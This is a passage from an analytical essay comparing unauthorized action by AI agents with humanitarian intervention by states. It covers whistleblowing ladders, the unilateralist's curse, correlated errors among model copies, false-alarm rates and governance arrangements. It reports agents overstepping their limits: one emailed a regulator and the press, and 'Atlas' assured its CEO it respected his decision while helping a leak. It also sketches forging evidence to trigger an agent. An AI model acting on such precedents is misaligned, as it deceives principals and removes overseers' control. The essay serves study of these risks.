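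They also reject what they call "random snitching". Their proposal is a ladder of authorized channels with internal compliance at the bottom, an independent auditor above it and a regulator at the top. A report counts as protected whistleblowing only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The agent had privileged access to the information that it discloses.
- It alleges non-trivial wrongdoing by the organization.
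- The allegation is coherent, and no reliable evidence contradicts it.
- It uses an authorized channel, and starts above the internal level only if the case is urgent.

If the internal level fails to act within set limits, the report can move to a higher level. Investigators would know the reporting agent only by a pseudonym unless they had special access. Breaking secrecy through an unauthorized channel would lead to a sanction.

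Opus 4's email about the drug trial would pass some of these tests. The company was about to destroy the data, so the case was arguably urgent enough to go directly to the regulator. But copying in ProPublica would fail, because the press is not on the escalation ladder. Atlas correctly started at the internal level. Its next step should have been an independent auditor, but its fictional employer had not provided one. Sending the evidence to outside researchers of its own choosing would count as an unauthorized disclosure.

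Anthropic already lets Claude use a channel that somebody with authority has opened, so the remaining disagreement is over whether companies should have to open one. Slavkovik and colleagues concede that companies have little reason to do so voluntarily, because the channels cost money, expose information that companies would rather keep private, and give attackers a new way to extract secrets. They therefore want governments to decide what machines may report and who is liable when a report is wrong. European Union law protects people who report breaches, but it is unclear whether that protection covers an engineer who builds a system to do the reporting.

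In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) also argues that AI systems should pass hard cases to people, particularly before doing something irreversible, and that formal authorization is not enough to make an action wise. This is a fair warning about the ladder, because a company could meet its requirements with a compliance office that closes every case. Letting a case move up when the internal level fails to act helps only if somebody outside the company can see that failure.

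Slavkovik and colleagues would also forbid agents from obstructing people who want to report wrongdoing. This rule is easier to accept than a right for agents to report, since a person makes the decision and existing law may protect her. If an employee asks, an agent could explain how to contact a regulator or what evidence to keep. Atlas, by contrast, chose Jenny, supplied the evidence and urged her to use it. The boundary will not always be so clear, because an agent that honestly tells an employee what it has found in the files may give her a reason to report it outside the company.

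## What carries over from states to AI agents, and what does not

Searches in October 2026 found no author who directly compares an AI agent's unauthorized action with humanitarian intervention, so the parallels below are inferences from the cases, except where a named source makes the point.

Some work addresses related questions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will use powerful AI to destroy them. They suggest, among other things, writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. A model that followed such a rule strictly would presumably also refuse to help Annan's imagined coalition enter Rwanda. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that states have a responsibility to protect people from AI. Leveringhaus studies how rescuers' use of drones and information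 technology affects the ethics of humanitarian intervention.

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, had language models play a national leader deciding whether to go to war. One scenario resembles Benghazi, in which government forces are about to assault a coastal city and advisers propose air strikes to protect civilians. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave intervention an average score of 35.5 out of 100. Strong support at home raised the score by about 25 points and a high chance of victory by 22. Across all five scenarios, civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the negative consequences. These models are long out of date and were deciding for a state, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current agent would act by itself. But the averages also varied between models, from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. If several models could each act alone, the most willing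 one would determine whether an intervention happened.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any one of several well-meaning agents can carry out an act alone, harmful acts happen too often. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits, and it took only one landowner who thought they would do little harm for the release to happen.

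Suppose a rescue would do more harm than good, and its true value is −1 on some scale. The agents are neither selfish nor biased towards acting, but each estimates the value with a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero, so it acts wrongly whenever its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. Five independent agents all hold back 42 per cent of the time (0.84⁵), so at least one acts wrongly 58 per cent of the time. With twenty agents, the figure is 97 per cent.

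The same assumptions give results for other ways of deciding, and for a beneficial rescue worth +1:

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful rescue goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial rescue goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five independent agents | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Five independent agents, each with a veto | Under 0.1% | 42% |
| A majority of five independent agents | 3% | 97% |
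| Five perfect copies of one agent, under any of these rules | 16% | 84% |

Bostrom and colleagues treat the Security Council's veto as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since one member's misjudgment can stop a good action. In this model, five well-meaning permanent members would block a beneficial rescue 58 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore a good reason to consult others before acting, but a weaker reason to obey a body in which any one member can block action. Real members have their own interests and share information, so the model's figures illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates of how often the Council would err.

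Agents that cannot consult each other can set themselves a stricter standard for acting. If the values of possible rescues are also normally distributed around zero, each of four agents should act only when its estimate exceeds 1. This cuts the chance of a rescue worth −1 from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. A rescue worth +1 still happens 94 per cent of the time, because any of the four can carry it out. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that an agent may keep its own opinion while deferring to the group's decision, which they call "comply in action, defy in thought". Atlas did roughly the reverse when it told its chief executive it respected his decision and then helped with a leak.

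Critics object that the unilateralist's curse is too weak an argument against acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that a rule against acting alone might not have improved history. Their own example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. India's invasion of East Pakistan is a similar case, since 104 governments voted for a withdrawal. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw in agents as such, because an agent that allows for it, for example by raising its standard for acting, largely escapes it.

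Bostrom and colleagues answer that good unilateral acts may simply be more memorable than bad ones. They add that other pressures may have kept people from acting alone as often as they should, in which case the unilateralist's curse would have brought them closer to the right amount of unilateral action. States face such pressures because interventions are expensive and soldiers may die in them. An AI agent that emails a regulator risks nothing comparable, so little holds it back except its training and technical limits.

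### Copies of one model share their errors

The figure of 58 per cent assumes that the five agents err independently. Five perfect copies of one model, given the same evidence, will all reach the same judgement, so the chance of a wrongful rescue stays at 16 per cent. In a single case, copying therefore removes the curse, but it also removes the benefit of a vote, because agreement from the other four copies adds no information.

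The danger appears when copies work in many places. Suppose agents in 10,000 offices each face a similar situation in which a rescue would be worth −1. Independent agents would make about 1,600 mistakes. Perfect copies would all judge this kind of situation the same way, so there is an 84 per cent chance that none makes the mistake and a 16 per cent chance that all 10,000 do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but scattered mistakes give people time to notice a pattern, whereas a shared mistake can do damage everywhere before anyone has seen it. However, a developer that finds the mistake can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with governments.

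Real copies fall between these extremes, since they see different files and their answers vary by chance. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model contributed about as much forecasting power as 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single agent 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for agents running the same model and 0.40 for agents running different ones.

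A second opinion from another company's model is therefore better than one from a copy, but it is far from independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many agents will run on a small number of similar models, because few organizations can afford to build the most capable ones.

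*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a limit on how much information extra agents can add. Suppose all the agents rely on the same source, whose error has variance σ², and each agent adds a reading error with variance ν². If the reading errors of any two agents have correlation γ, the total information can never exceed 1/(σ² + γν²), however many agents there are. With both variances at 1 and a correlation of 0.5, one agent provides 0.5 units of information and a million provide about 0.67.

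*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that shared errors hurt teams in some tasks and helped them in others.

### False alarms when emergencies are rare

Suppose a company's agents hold 10 million conversations, and 100 of these involve a real emergency, such as a planned killing. A detector catches 99 per cent of the emergencies and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other conversations. (These figures are invented.)

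1. It raises 99 true alarms.
2. It raises about 10,000 false ones, which is 0.1 per cent of 9,999,900.
3. Of 10,099 alarms, 99 are right, or about one in 100.

In the earlier example of a fraud-detecting agent, nearly one report in ten was right, mainly because fraud was ten times as common as what the detector looks for here. Even half the alarms here would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than one conversation in 100,000.

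A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. A human reviewer who was as accurate as the detector, but made unrelated mistakes, would leave 98 true alarms and about ten false ones. If the second check is a copy of the same model, and their errors correlate at 0.68, as in the forecasting experiment, about 6,800 false alarms remain and only one alarm in 70 is true. Forecasting errors may not resemble errors about emergencies, but the correlation would have to be close to zero for the copy to help much.

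How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what its agent does when it raises one. If the agent asks the person what is going on and offers a helpline number, 10,000 mistakes are a nuisance. If it calls the police, 10,000 people may have to explain a crime novel or a bad joke to an officer at the door. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* warns that such mistakes would harm people who are merely curious. A government deciding whether to intervene looks at a few crises and can spend weeks on each, so it has less excuse for false alarms, but each of its mistakes can kill thousands.

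### Where an agent is worse placed than a state, and where it is better placed

A government that doubts a report of a massacre can send diplomats, question refugees or study satellite images, whereas an agent may have nothing to check a forged file against. States also act on bad evidence, but nobody can test a deception on NATO in advance. Someone who wants an agent to block a rival's access to its own accounts could try forged documents on a private copy of the model until one works, then give that one to the agent.

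An agent can also be mistaken about its permission, whereas governments know whether the Security Council has voted, even if they dispute what a resolution allows. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases of agents exceeding what their principals had authorized, and its test scenarios include malicious inputs that distort what an agent thinks it may do. Legitimate instructions also leave gaps. In an example from *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a user tells an agent to make a million dollars on a retail platform, without saying which customers it may target or how. The Security Council left NATO similar discretion in Libya by authorizing "all necessary measures".

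Asking is much easier for an agent than for a state. A coalition must persuade the Security Council, whereas an agent can often send its principal a question and get an answer within minutes. ICISS wanted interveners always to ask first, which is a more reasonable demand of an agent because asking takes so little time. But the highly autonomous systems discussed in *The Law of Stop* (2026) have at most an occasional human overseer, so there may be nobody available to answer. Asking can also warn the wrongdoer, as Dallaire's visit to Rwanda's president apparently did.

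Philosophers struggle over how an intervener could learn whether a whole population wants rescue, but an agent talking to a person in danger can ask her. The agent loses this advantage when the victim is a third party.

Punishment does little to hold either states or AI agents accountable. The states in these cases mostly escaped it, and courts cannot fine or imprison an AI agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) proposes controlling agents partly through technical limits on what they can do, instead of through the incentives and penalties that work on people. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) finds that one of the tests in the law of war assumes a human made the operative decisions. The test breaks down when a civilian deploys a system that plans and carries out its own cyberattacks. An agent's developer can at least read the logs, retrain the model or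 withdraw it. Compensation remains a gap, because someone other than the agent has to pay the person it wrongly accused.

The means available to an agent are usually far milder than bombing, so it needs less certainty before acting. A warning that wastes ten minutes of a manager's time is worth sending even if it is probably wrong. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) discusses how people should treat machines, but it offers a test of restraint that is useful here. You may grab a mugger's arm, because that stops only the mugging, but you may not tie up and gag a man to keep him from lying on his tax form, because that also stops everything else he was entitled to do. By this test, an agent that declines to send one fraudulent payment interferes very little, while one that locks a company's staff out of their systems goes too far, because it also stops their legitimate work. Some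 agents will control power grids or hospital equipment, and their actions may not be much milder than bombing.

### Four arrangements

States have tried or proposed four ways of dealing with unauthorized rescue, and each would work differently for AI agents.

Under a strict ban, the agent may refuse to take part and may warn the people it is talking to, but it may not act outside its authority. This is close to what developers require now. It limits the damage from forged evidence and from a mistaken rule that every copy follows. But it can also prevent rescues that the same ban on states would not, because a dependably obedient agent would never break it, as India broke the Charter's ban when it invaded East Pakistan.

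A written exception would let an agent act without authorization if certain conditions hold, as Britain claims states may. Like a state, the agent would judge its own case, but on worse evidence. If the conditions were published, a forger would also know what evidence to fake. But a developer, unlike a state, can test the wording on thousands of invented cases, including innocent ones, before giving any agent the power to use it. An exception would probably need a large set of worked cases as well as the written conditions. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model only for following its general principles, its score for carrying out harmful requests rose from 22.6 to 26.7. When they also graded it on criteria written for each practice case, the score fell to 14.9.

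Some lawyers wanted NATO's intervention in Kosovo treated as a **tolerated breach**, in which the ban stands but others judge a justified violation leniently afterwards. This works badly for AI. A person who escapes punishment still has reason to fear the next trial, but an agent has no such fear unless its training supplies something like it. And if a developer reviews a breach, approves of it and leaves the model unchanged, every copy is likely to do the same in similar cases, so tolerating the breach becomes an unwritten permission. Reviewing breaches is still worthwhile because it shows the developer what to correct.

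The principals can consent in advance by agreeing on what an agent may report and to whom, much as African governments accepted Article 4(h) before they knew who would need it. False alarms then go to a trained reviewer instead of a newspaper. If one reviewer can check 50 alarms a day, the 10,099 alarms in the example would take about 200 working days, and a large company can afford that salary. The consent could expire and come up for review, as Brazil wanted for military mandates. Patell and Guest warn that a state's promise loses credibility if its aims may change later. A new version of a model raises a similar doubt, so the permission could lapse whenever the developer replaces the model.

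The hardest case for all four is a principal who is the wrongdoer. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that an agent has at least two masters, the organization that produces it and the user it serves, and that only the producer can inspect and change its internal workings. It matters a great deal which of them is at fault:

| Arrangement | The user is the wrongdoer | The company that controls the agent is the wrongdoer |
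|---|---|---|
| Strict ban | The agent refuses, and the user may turn to another tool | The agent refuses, but does not alert anyone outside |
| Written exception | The agent may step in, if the evidence is genuine | The agent may step in, unless the company has deleted the exception |
| Tolerated breach | The company can judge the agent's act fairly | The company judges an act against itself, and may hold the only logs |
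| Advance consent | A report to the company can stop the harm | A report helps only if it reaches an outsider and the company cannot block it |

Advance consent works best when the user is dishonest, because the company can stop him and usually has a reason to. When the company is dishonest, advance consent faces the same problem that kept Article 4(h) from working in Burundi, where presidents had to authorize action against a fellow president. Reporting channels for human staff already have this weakness. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's channel ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint.

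A written exception looks stronger here because it lets the agent go directly to a regulator, but it protects victims only from a company that uses an agent and cannot change it. A developer that wants to hide a crime can first retrain its own model not to report. A reporting channel that the law requires and a regulator runs and inspects would be harder to remove quietly. Without one, an agent whose developer is the wrongdoer can only refuse, whether it operates under advance consent or a strict ban.
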